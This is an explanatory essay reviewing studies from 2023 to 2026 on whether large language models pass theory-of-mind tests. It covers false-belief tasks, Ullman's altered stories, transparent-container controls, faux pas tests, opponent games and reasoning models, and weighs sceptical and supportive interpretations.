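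The story about the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" comes from this set. After each version, the model completed a sentence in which Sam, who has found the bag, calls a friend to say what is in it. The table shows how often GPT-4, the newest model in the study, gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

| Version of the story | Right answer | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the label and doesn't look inside | Chocolate | 100% |
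| Sam looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | 88.5% |
| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam what is in the bag, and Sam believes it | Popcorn | 99.6% |

A model that always repeated the label would fail when Sam looks inside or hears from the cousin. One that always named the real contents would fail the false-belief story, and one that always assumed Sam was wrong would fail all three controls. The reversed stories detect a model that is biased toward the word "popcorn". In the controls for the unexpected-transfer tasks, which work the same way, John watches the cat being moved, Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark takes the cat out to play and puts it back where it was.

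Each of the eight stories in a task came with one question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. Guessing at random between two answers would succeed about once in 65,000 tries. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the average for six-year-olds across 178 earlier studies. Those children did not have to pass seven further stories to get credit for one, so the comparison, if anything, understates GPT-4's relative performance. GPT-4 did better on unexpected contents (90%) than on unexpected transfer (60%).

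GPT-3.5, the basis of the original claim, did much worse than GPT-4. The November 2022 model had solved 90% of the tasks in the March version of the preprint. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories and to 20% when he added the controls, which is lower than the average three-year-old's score. So on many tasks it had answered correctly about a mistaken character but would have answered incorrectly about one who knew the facts. The evidence from early 2023 was therefore too weak to support Kosinski's original claim. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, so the case for theory of mind now depended on GPT-4.

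Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two types of task, and took this as a sign that a single ability lay behind both. But most of the eleven models solved few tasks or none, and the newest did best on both types. General improvement in reading stories would produce the same correlation.

The controls do not rule out the possibility that GPT-4 used a fairly simple rule: name the real contents if the character has looked or heard about them, and otherwise name the contents given on the label. This rule gives the right answer in all eight stories about the bag. It is roughly equivalent to the perception and belief-updating terms in BToM, which link what Sally sees to what she believes, but it does not cover what she wants or how she will act on it. Other kinds of test are needed to determine whether GPT-4 had learned something this narrow or something more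 general.

### Hints, irony and faux pas

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used five tests, which covered false belief, irony, hints (a friend beside a closed window remarks that it's hot), "strange stories" about things like misdirection, and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. They gave each test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 15 separate sessions. The study involved 1,907 people in all, and about 50 took each of these tests. The table compares the models' results with theirs.

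| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level | Level | Level |
| Irony | Above | Below | Below |
| Hints | Above | Level | Below |
| Strange stories | Above | Level | Below |
| Faux pas | Below | Below | Above |

Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for all the published tests, in case the models had memorised the old ones. GPT-4 did no worse on the new items. On the false-belief test, people and models all scored close to the maximum, so it could not have detected a difference between them.

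Oddly, the weakest model outperformed people on the faux pas test, but the strongest did not. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The models had to say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. She didn't, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not give enough information to tell, even though it readily recognised that Jill would be hurt.

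Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 could not infer what Lisa knew, it identified both possibilities but could not rank them, or it ranked them correctly but was too cautious to commit to an answer. To test these, they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then got every item right, which supports the third explanation.

LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. In the original test, the right answer to the last question is always that the speaker did not know, so a model that always gives that answer gets a perfect score. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely the speaker was to know, they found that LLaMA2-70B's apparent advantage was illusory.

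Strachan and colleagues also tested perturbations, small changes to a test story that researchers expect people to handle easily, such as making the containers transparent. Tomer Ullman had used changes of this kind to challenge Kosinski's preprint. The GPT models did badly on them, as they had in Ullman's tests, but 757 people who took the same items also failed half of them. Those failures don't show that people lack theory of mind, so a model's failure on such an item is weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless people pass the item. The study could not determine whether people and models failed for the same reason. Either might have answered as if the story were the familiar version, or failed to take into account that people can see through glass.

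### Longer chains of belief

To test the links between mental states more systematically, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built BigToM, a set of tests based on a causal template that connects what a character perceives to what the character believes and does. BToM formalises the same chain, and Noah Goodman, one of the researchers who built BigToM, had earlier worked with Baker on the 2006 Bayesian model of false belief. Kosinski counts BigToM among the studies that found abilities like theory of mind in language models. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of such test sets as mixed.

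Street and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied beliefs about beliefs. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each followed by ten true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states and ten about plain facts. They included the reader's own thought when counting mental states, so the Sally-Anne question, which psychologists usually call first-order, is second-order for them. Their statements went up to the sixth order. For comparison, they collected 29,259 answers from people in Britain, each of whom read one story and judged one statement.

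People got 90% of the statements about mental states right, GPT-4 89%, and Google's Flan-PaLM 84%. On sixth-order statements, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%. That difference was six answers out of 56 and was not statistically significant, though Street and colleagues describe GPT-4's result as better than human performance. The human scores are based on the answer that most people gave to each statement. The majority answer is usually more accurate than a typical person's, so the comparison may understate how well the models did against individuals.

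The three other models scored between 50% and 59%, and one of them, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything. PaLM is Flan-PaLM without the additional training on instructions. It is as large and learned from the same text, but got only 59% of the mental-state statements right. It also got only 60% of the factual statements right, against 94% for Flan-PaLM. Because PaLM was bad at answering questions of any kind, its score is weak evidence that it lacked a theory of mind or that the additional training brought one out.

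All these results are now old. Street and colleagues tested the Google models in February 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024, though the journal version of their paper appeared in January 2026.

### Simpler explanations

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a July 2025 letter in PNAS about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to one that animal researchers have faced for decades. An animal that seems to read minds may only have learned which cues go with which outcomes, and ruling this out takes many different experiments. Pang and colleagues think the same standard should apply to language models, and that passing one kind of task doesn't meet it.

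Pang and colleagues first suggest that developers may have deliberately trained the newer models on such tasks, which would explain the sudden jump in scores. A model trained this way would be expected to attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance when a story has the usual form but the container is transparent. They also point out that people with a theory of mind wrote the training texts and rated the models' answers. A model might therefore reproduce the results of these people's reasoning by recognising patterns, without being able to reason about minds itself. To test this, they propose tasks with new characters and objects and a form radically different from anything in the literature.

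Kosinski had already addressed parts of this. In the 2024 paper, he argues that a model could not adapt a memorised solution to the controls and reversed stories without something like theory of mind. He also offers another explanation for failures with transparent containers, which is that the model may not understand transparency. In Dolan's interview, he responded to people who dismiss the models' success as "mere" pattern recognition. He said that human intelligence could be described in the same way, since the brain also learns by extrapolating from patterns it has met.

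OpenAI has not published what it trained GPT-4 on, so it may have deliberately trained the model in theory of mind. If it did, Kosinski would be wrong that the ability emerged spontaneously, though the models might still have it. The transparent container is a less decisive test than Pang and colleagues suggest, because people failed many of the altered stories in Strachan and colleagues' study. Kosinski's defence of the controls is also open to question, because a model could pass the stories about the bag using only the short rule about looking and hearing.

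A broader objection is that no computer program can understand anything. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside doesn't. Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in the room, but thinks it is more like a single neuron than a whole network. He imagines a perfect copy of a Chinese speaker's brain in which a tiny room like this does the job of each neuron. He would credit the copy with theory of mind, although none of the workers in the rooms understands Chinese. He argues that if the copy were built up from a single neuron, theory of mind would have to appear at some point, and that a language model is somewhere between the single neuron and the full copy.

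Anyone who accepts that the copy has a mind cannot deny that language models could have one just because their parts follow simple rules. The argument does not show how close today's models are to having a mind, and Kosinski leaves that for the reader to judge.

### Playing against an opponent

In all the tests described so far, the models answered questions about characters in a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had 251 people and several language models play games in which it helps to anticipate an opponent. "Mentalization" is another term for theory of mind. They collected the models' data between August and October 2025.

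In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking pays only if the employer doesn't inspect. The employer was a computer program that tracked the employee's habits and took into account what the employee would expect it to do. Some models played under two conditions, one of which required them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table gives the average payoff per round.

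| Player | Ordinary instructions | Told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5, which reasons before answering by default, did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 once it had to make predictions. Under ordinary instructions, DeepSeek's model chose to work in about 1% of rounds, so it hardly responded to the employer.

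All three models earned more with the instruction, but their predictions don't show that it made them better at reading their opponent. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, DeepSeek's model did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from being less repetitive.

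Sohail and colleagues therefore looked beyond the payoffs and fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to each group's choices, much as an observer in BToM works back from actions to what produced them. A model in which players consider how their own choices will influence the opponent fitted both people and GPT-5 best, though it captured GPT-5's play less completely. In simulations using this model, the simulated people changed their choice from one round to the next about as often as the real people had, but the simulated GPT-5 did so in only 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself.

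The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest did not reason about the player, and the most sophisticated reasoned about what the player expected of it. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it did better as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. However, the conditions favoured GPT-5, which had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit. People had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds.

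GPT-5's results are the strongest evidence here that a language model can use information about another player to guide its own choices, which the stories about Sally and Sam don't require. The results are weaker evidence that GPT-5 attributes beliefs to that player, because each opponent was a program following a rule. A player could beat such a program by learning the patterns in its moves, without attributing beliefs to it.

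## The view that success on the tests is shallow

Sceptics think that language models pass false-belief tests by learning patterns, without attributing beliefs to anyone, much as a player could beat Sohail and colleagues' programs. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, made the best-known case for this view in February 2023, the month Kosinski posted his preprint. Cottier (2023), in *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, quotes him as saying that Kosinski's claim would be "a watershed moment" if it were true. To test the claim, Ullman changed a few details in two of Kosinski's own stories.

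### Eight altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) used Kosinski's sentence completions to test GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's preprint, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

One story was about Sam and the opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and GPT-3.5 had to complete one sentence about what she believes is in it and another about what she loves eating. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. The model had to complete sentences about where John thinks the cat is and where he will look for it when he gets home. The table shows the model's preferred answers.

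| Version of the story | Right answer | Belief | Food she loves, or place he will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bag, original** | Chocolate | Chocolate, 99% | Chocolate, 82% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% | Popcorn, 58% |
| Sam cannot read | Neither | Chocolate, 98% | Chocolate, 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% | Chocolate, 81% |
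| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% | Chocolate, 63% |
| **Cat, original** | Basket | Basket, 98% | Basket, 98% |
| The box is transparent, and a glass chest replaces the basket | Box | Chest, 94% | Chest, 90% |
| The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around | Box | Basket, 97% | Basket, 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box, and John believes him | Box | Basket, 97% | Basket, 94% |
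| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket, 99% | Basket, 54% |

In 15 of the 16 completions for altered stories, GPT-3.5 gave the answer that fitted the original story. The exception was the completion about what Sam loves eating when the bag is transparent. Ullman first reported that the model got this wrong too, preferring "chocolate" (53%), but later traced the result to an extra space he had typed in the prompt.

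In the story about the cat, GPT-3.5 still wrongly chose the first container when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room, when the cat's tail was sticking out of an opaque box, and when John had asked Mark to move the cat.

Some of these stories are better tests than others. If Sam cannot read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to expect either food, so the model's mistake is to be nearly certain. The cat stories all keep a sentence from the original about not knowing what happened in the room, which is hard to reconcile with Mark's phone call. The clearest tests are the bag that Sam filled and the question about Mark, since both assume only that people remember what they have done.

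### Why a few failures might outweigh many successes

Ullman argues that eight failures should not be dismissed as outliers, even though GPT-3.5 had solved 37 of Kosinski's 40 original tasks. In his analogy, a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to say that the machine has mastered 99% of multiplication. The failure suggests that it memorised the answers to small problems, because a general method would also work on large ones. Its success on the small problems doesn't help to decide between memorisation and a general method, because both predict it.

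Ullman also argues that researchers should begin by strongly presuming that a language model lacks theory of mind, because people are quick to see minds where there are none, just as they see faces in clouds. He does not doubt that a machine could have theory of mind, but he thinks we may judge a mind by how it works as well as by what it does. For example, we can ignore a recorded message that tells us to have a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words. He therefore rejects Kosinski's dilemma and holds that the tests can be valid for children but not for machines.

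The multiplication analogy has a weakness. Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, because it takes more steps than 5 × 5 and they lose track. A failure on a harder problem can therefore come from limited memory or attention. Ullman's argument works only if the altered stories are no harder than the originals for anyone who understands beliefs, which he assumed without testing people.

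### Clever Hans

Eight stories and one model are also a small basis for a general conclusion. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested 15 models on six sets of questions. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner.

The results varied widely between test sets. The best model got 96% on questions about the feelings and motives of triangles and circles in short scenes. On a set about what follows from statements such as "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen", no model beat the 63% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. On faux pas stories, the best model answered every question correctly for only 27% of the stories, slightly below the 30% it would have got with the same strategy.

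Shapira and colleagues then applied Ullman's alterations to the rest of Kosinski's stories. On the original unexpected-transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It got 83% right when somebody told the character about the move, and 69% when the question was about the person who moved the object. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them. An older OpenAI model scored 67% and 71% on those two versions.

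One would expect this decline if newer models had learned the classic story so well that they gave its answer whenever a new story resembled it. The older model may have scored higher just because it was less prone to give that answer. But the study used only 73 transfer stories of five kinds, so each percentage depends on a small number of stories.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that models may learn this shortcut because people rarely write down what is obvious. A story in which somebody looks for a cat and finds it in plain view is dull, so a program trained on human writing may have learned to expect a surprise. Training models to be helpful could strengthen this expectation by encouraging them to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character can't read. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, point out that some of Shapira and colleagues' stories also encourage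 it. One describes a hard drive that holds audio files and "yet, confusingly" is labeled "video files". A reader may take these words as a sign that somebody is about to be confused, and so overlook the boss who tells the engineer to ignore the label.

Shortcuts can also produce right answers. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. Kosinski's reversed stories guard against this shortcut. Simple memorising does not explain every right answer either. Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the public version of one question set and on a version that its creators had kept secret, and found no significant difference between the two versions.

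In one exchange, ChatGPT gave the familiar false-belief answer to a story that did not call for it. Natalie and Michal are in a room together when Natalie puts a ring into box A and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen Michal move the ring, though nothing in the story suggests that she had left or looked away. When the story did send her out of the room, ChatGPT answered correctly. It therefore failed a true-belief control, in a story with no transparent containers.

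Shapira and colleagues ran a larger comparison that also avoided transparent containers. In their stories, people enter and leave rooms while objects change places, and some information is left out or repeated. When questions about beliefs about beliefs are excluded, GPT-4 answered every question correctly for 52% of these stories, compared with 87% of Kosinski's. GPT-3.5 always correctly identified the object's real location, but it was right only 73% of the time about where a character would look.

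### Physics or beliefs?

The transparent containers are still the sceptics' most famous example, but there is an obvious reason models may fail on them, which is that they don't know how transparent objects work. Keller and Eisenmann note that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag. Shapira and colleagues concede that the task requires some knowledge of physics, which they presume a blind baby would lack too. If the models lack only this knowledge, their errors are weak evidence about theory of mind.

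Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. To understand such a story, a reader has to fill in several steps that the text leaves out: a transparent container lets people see inside, someone reading its label will look at it, and someone who looks will recognise the contents. Pi and colleagues added these steps to the story one at a time to see which helped.

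The study used 14 stories. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered each version 20 times. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
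| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at it carefully, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Stating that anyone can see inside the container made no difference, so not knowing what "transparent" means cannot be the main problem. Only sentences about Anna helped. Telling GPT-4 that she looked at the container doubled its score, but it still chose the label more than half the time. It usually answered correctly only when the story said that she recognised the contents.

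Pi and colleagues considered two other explanations for that jump. The extra sentence put more words between the label and the question, and it mentioned something going on in Anna's mind. They therefore tried other sentences in its place. GPT-4 scored 27% with a sentence of the same length in which Anna recognises what the label says, and 56% with one in which she "visualizes" what is inside. Both sentences raised the score, but not enough to explain the 90%.

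Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, because the added sentence improved its answers without making the story more like the classic one. Their other conclusion, that its theory of mind falls short of a person's, seems better supported. Saying that Anna recognises what is inside comes close to stating what she believes, so the model only has to connect her delight with a food that she knows is there.

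In BToM's terms, the added sentence supplies the result of perception and belief updating. Given that result, GPT-4 could often make the remaining inferences, but it had trouble working out what a person in Anna's position would notice. That is a judgment about her mind as well as about the plastic, so the experiment weakens the defense that the models lack only physical knowledge.

This also helps reconcile the study with Kosinski's. GPT-4 did well on Kosinski's controls, which state plainly that the character looked inside, watched the move or heard about it. It also did fairly well on Shapira and colleagues' stories in which somebody tells the character. But it failed when it had to infer from the scene that the character would see the object. The exchange about the ring suggests ChatGPT could make the same mistake when two people were simply in a room together.

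### People fail too

The adults tested by Strachan and colleagues failed half of the altered stories and had trouble with the same two versions on which GPT-4 scored zero. According to the study's supplement, they often expected a character to go to the old place even when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them. They did better when somebody had announced the move and when the question was about the person who had moved the object.

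In the two hard versions, the character can learn the truth only after coming back into the room, so a reader may reasonably picture John heading for the old spot before he has looked around. These versions are therefore poor evidence against the models. The announced move is better evidence, since people handled it but both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. Strachan and colleagues tested only transfer stories, so their results give no reason to discount GPT-3.5's errors about the bag.

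Ullman has since partly accepted this reply. He, Hu and Sosa accept that altered stories make extra demands, such as reasoning about materials or keeping track of more details, and they recommend measuring how people do instead of assuming that they will get everything right. They also note that the models did significantly worse than people on these stories, so a difference remains even when human errors are counted.

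Children provide a closer parallel to the ring story. When they begin to pass false-belief tasks, at about four, many start to *fail* true-belief controls that younger children pass, predicting that a character who watched the object move will still look in the old place. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) reports that they pass these controls again only at about eight to ten.

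Fabricius thinks the children use the same rule of thumb as in the three-box stories, that someone who cannot see the object will go to the wrong place. In many controls the character leaves after the move and cannot see into the container on returning, so the rule gives the wrong answer. Schidelko and Rakoczy think instead that the children understand beliefs but find the question so obvious that they suspect a trick.

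To decide between these explanations, Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven. Some heard a longer story with two characters, only one of whom was mistaken. This gives a reason to ask about the other character, although it also gives the children more to remember. Children who relied on the rule of thumb should have been right about only one of the two characters. Those who had already passed a false-belief test did well on both.

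Fabricius replied that the youngest children, aged about four and a half, scored only 55% on the true-belief question, no better than chance. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) answer that this figure includes children who had failed the earlier false-belief test. Among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75% right. This result supports their view, although they had not registered the analysis in advance. They also allow for a compromise in which children have the ability but sometimes fall back on a simpler rule.

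### What a failure can show

Shapira and colleagues state the strictest form of the sceptical principle, that a model which fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By that standard, many of the adults Strachan and colleagues tested do not have it either. The principle is reasonable as a demand for reliability in systems people will depend on, but it is too strict as a test of whether an ability exists.

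*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a weaker version. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on any task for which that ability is enough. When it fails one, we should become less confident that it has the ability, but how much less depends on how well something else could explain the failure. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks and not as separate letters, so the failure is only weak evidence that they can't count.

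People also sometimes answer a familiar question when asked a different one. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the story was changed so that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such mistakes don't prove that people or models are unable to reason.

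We treat the Moses question as a slip because the same people understand countless other questions. GPT-3.5 had no comparable record of success on questions about beliefs. Ullman's stories include eight beliefs for which the text either settles the answer or gives no basis for one. GPT-3.5 failed on seven of them, if its answer about the unreadable label is counted only as overconfidence. The failures included cases as simple as remembering what one has just written on a label. A strong bias toward the answers to the classic stories explains these results better than a general theory of mind with occasional lapses. The case against GPT-4 is weaker, because it could often use what a story said about a character's knowledge, and two of its worst results were on stories that also mislead people.

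Grzankowski and colleagues add that it is hard to say how different a new story has to be from familiar ones. If only the characters' names are changed, a model might still solve the story from memory. But people also rely on familiar examples, so sceptics cannot demand complete novelty and need to say in advance how much novelty would satisfy them.

Ullman deliberately did not provide a program for generating more variations. He argued that developers could train a model on its output until the model passed, without anyone learning whether it had acquired the concept or just covered more of the possible stories. In a footnote, he apologised for probably having spoiled his own eight variations for later researchers. Hu and colleagues call this kind of training "training away" a test, and compare it to adding each missed multiplication problem to a table of answers. They recommend testing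 openly available models that nobody updates after the test appears. The worry is reasonable, but it makes the sceptical view harder to refute, because it can be used to discount any later success. A sceptic who relies on it therefore has to examine how the model produces its answers.

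## Whether the failures persist in newer models

Ullman tested GPT-3.5 in early 2023, before the first reasoning models came out. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests the same kinds of alteration on several reasoning models. These models handle most of the alterations but still fail two almost every time.

### New stories on Ullman's principles

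Ullman's stories had been public for years, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones, with a shoe box in place of the bag of popcorn and a flower in place of the cat. They tested Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off entirely, so they tested it with and without reasoning.

The classic tests are no longer hard for these models. On three versions of the Sally-Anne story and three second-order versions, the only wrong answer came from Grok-3-mini, which mixed up what two characters knew. GPT-5 was also nearly perfect in an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experiment asked how likely a character with a false belief was to look in each container, and GPT-5 assigned about 100% to the correct one at every level of reasoning effort. The older GPT-4o assigned it only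 43% in one condition.

De Haan and colleagues asked two questions about each altered story. A model earned full marks if both its answer and its reasoning were right, and half marks if its reasoning came close or if it changed its answer when asked to explain it. The table gives the average score on each story, where 1 is perfect.

| Altered story | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
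|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shoe box is see-through | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A driver cannot read the road sign | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A friend has said what is in the box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The flower is in a transparent bag, then an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The flower is *on* a chest, then *on* a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
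| Lin phones Adu to say he will move the flower | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reasoning models did much better than GPT-3.5, which had failed nearly all of Ullman's versions. GPT-4 usually relied on the label in Pi and colleagues' similar stories, but three of the four reasoning models made no mistakes about the see-through shoe box.

With only 14 questions, though, a single answer can change a model's score by 7 percentage points, and some of the questions are badly worded. One ends with "True/False?" after a statement that Jake is a shoe enthusiast and is delighted to find the box. DeepSeek R1 alternated between treating the delight as a fact of the story and as the claim to be judged, then answered "true" on the grounds that it was stated in the story. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a version of one of Ullman's clearest tests, the question about the person who moved the object, but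 they report no scores for it.

### A flower on a suitcase

In the story that every model failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. While he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase and goes to a swimming class. Adu comes back and enters the room. The story ends with the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The task was to state where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is.

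De Haan and colleagues expect "suitcase", because the flower is in plain view and Adu will see it when he walks in. If the flower had been moved from *inside* the chest to inside the suitcase, the answer to both questions would be "chest". BToM's perception term captures the difference. Suppose that on his way home Adu is 95% sure that the flower is on the chest. With closed containers, the room would look the same to him wherever the flower was, so he would stay 95% sure. With the flower in the open, he sees it on the suitcase. Suppose he would see this 99% of the time if the flower were there, and 1% of the time, by mistake, if it were on the chest. By Bayes' rule, his confidence that it is on the chest falls to 16%.

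This assumes that Adu has looked, which the story doesn't say. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room. The new version leaves this out and ends by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened, although seeing the flower on the suitcase would tell him that somebody had moved it. A careful reader could conclude that he hasn't seen it yet. The phrase "will look for" also supports this reading, since people rarely look for something they can already see. "Chest" is therefore a defensible answer, especially to the first question. De Haan and colleagues did not give their stories to people, and the adults in Strachan and colleagues' study often chose the old place in similar stories, so the zeros in this row are weak evidence that the models lack something people have.

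Claude listed the events correctly, including that the flower was on the chest and then on the suitcase. It then called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, "chest", without mentioning what Adu would see on entering. This suggests that it did not weigh the story's ambiguity, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at its answer.

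De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the two stories require a mental picture of the scene. The shoe box story counts against this, since it also requires understanding that people can see through transparent things. But that story says that the contents are visible, and Jake must be looking at the box to read its label. In the flower stories, the reader has to infer that Adu looks. GPT-4 had trouble with the same step in Pi and colleagues' experiment. The models may be bad at working out what a person would notice, or the familiar story may lead them to skip this step, and 14 questions are too few to tell which.

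### What the extra reasoning adds

On the five stories that the models could mostly handle, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning and 7 without. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding an answer it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new way of thinking about minds. They cite research on other kinds of problems, in which reinforcement learning helped models find solutions more efficiently but did not expand the range of problems they could solve.

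Their best illustration is the box that Jake filled with toys and labelled "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude said that Jake would believe the label, which would "override his memory". When asked why, it reversed itself and explained that Jake had put the toys there himself. This fits the idea that Claude had the knowledge but at first failed to use it. However, its reply began "You're right to question this!", so it seems to have taken the neutral question as a hint that it was wrong. Ruling that out would require testing whether it also abandons right answers when asked why.

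The three-point gap comes entirely from half marks on six questions. De Haan and colleagues also judged one version of Claude by its reasoning and the other by its reply to the follow-up question. Both versions have been through the same training, so comparing them cannot show what the training added. To measure that, as de Haan and colleagues say, researchers would need to compare a reasoning model with the model it was built from, and give both many attempts at each problem.

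De Haan and colleagues also draw on results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for slightly older models. They emphasise that reasoning models usually scored higher overall. One test used a reworded collection of Sally-Anne stories, and its results look less encouraging when split into false-belief stories and true-belief controls.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Average |
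|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini got almost every false-belief story right but most of the controls wrong, and its average score did not change. The extra effort had made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken. The larger o1 had the same bias, but extra effort reduced it. ChatGPT made the same error in Shapira and colleagues' story about the ring, as do many children between about four and eight. Kim and colleagues' stories contain no transparent containers, so they are better evidence than the flower on the suitcase that early reasoning models still relied on the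 familiar pattern. Their results do not include GPT-5 or Claude.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, also doubt that reasoning helps in general. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and worse in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations. On HiToM, where beliefs are nested up to four deep, the reasoning models did worse in three of five pairings, and OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest effort setting and 69% at its highest.

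Part of this may be an artefact of limits on response length. Where the settings allowed it, Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so the limit may have cut many of them short. When Gong and colleagues made one small model stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. They interpret this as a sign that the model had been overthinking, but the score would also be expected to rise if the model had been reaching the limit before it finished answering. Van Duijn and colleagues regard the cause as an open question.

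### Searching for stories that models fail

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports much lower scores. Sclar and colleagues built a program, ExploreToM, that assembles stories from a list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it (by salting an apple, for example), or tell others something in private or in public. A character may also watch in secret, or be too distracted to notice what happens. After each action, the program updates its record of where everything is, what each character knows, and what each thinks the others know. It can therefore write questions such as "Does Anne think that Charles knows the apple is salted?" and work out the answers without using a language model. When Sclar and colleagues checked 100 of these answers by hand, they agreed with 99.

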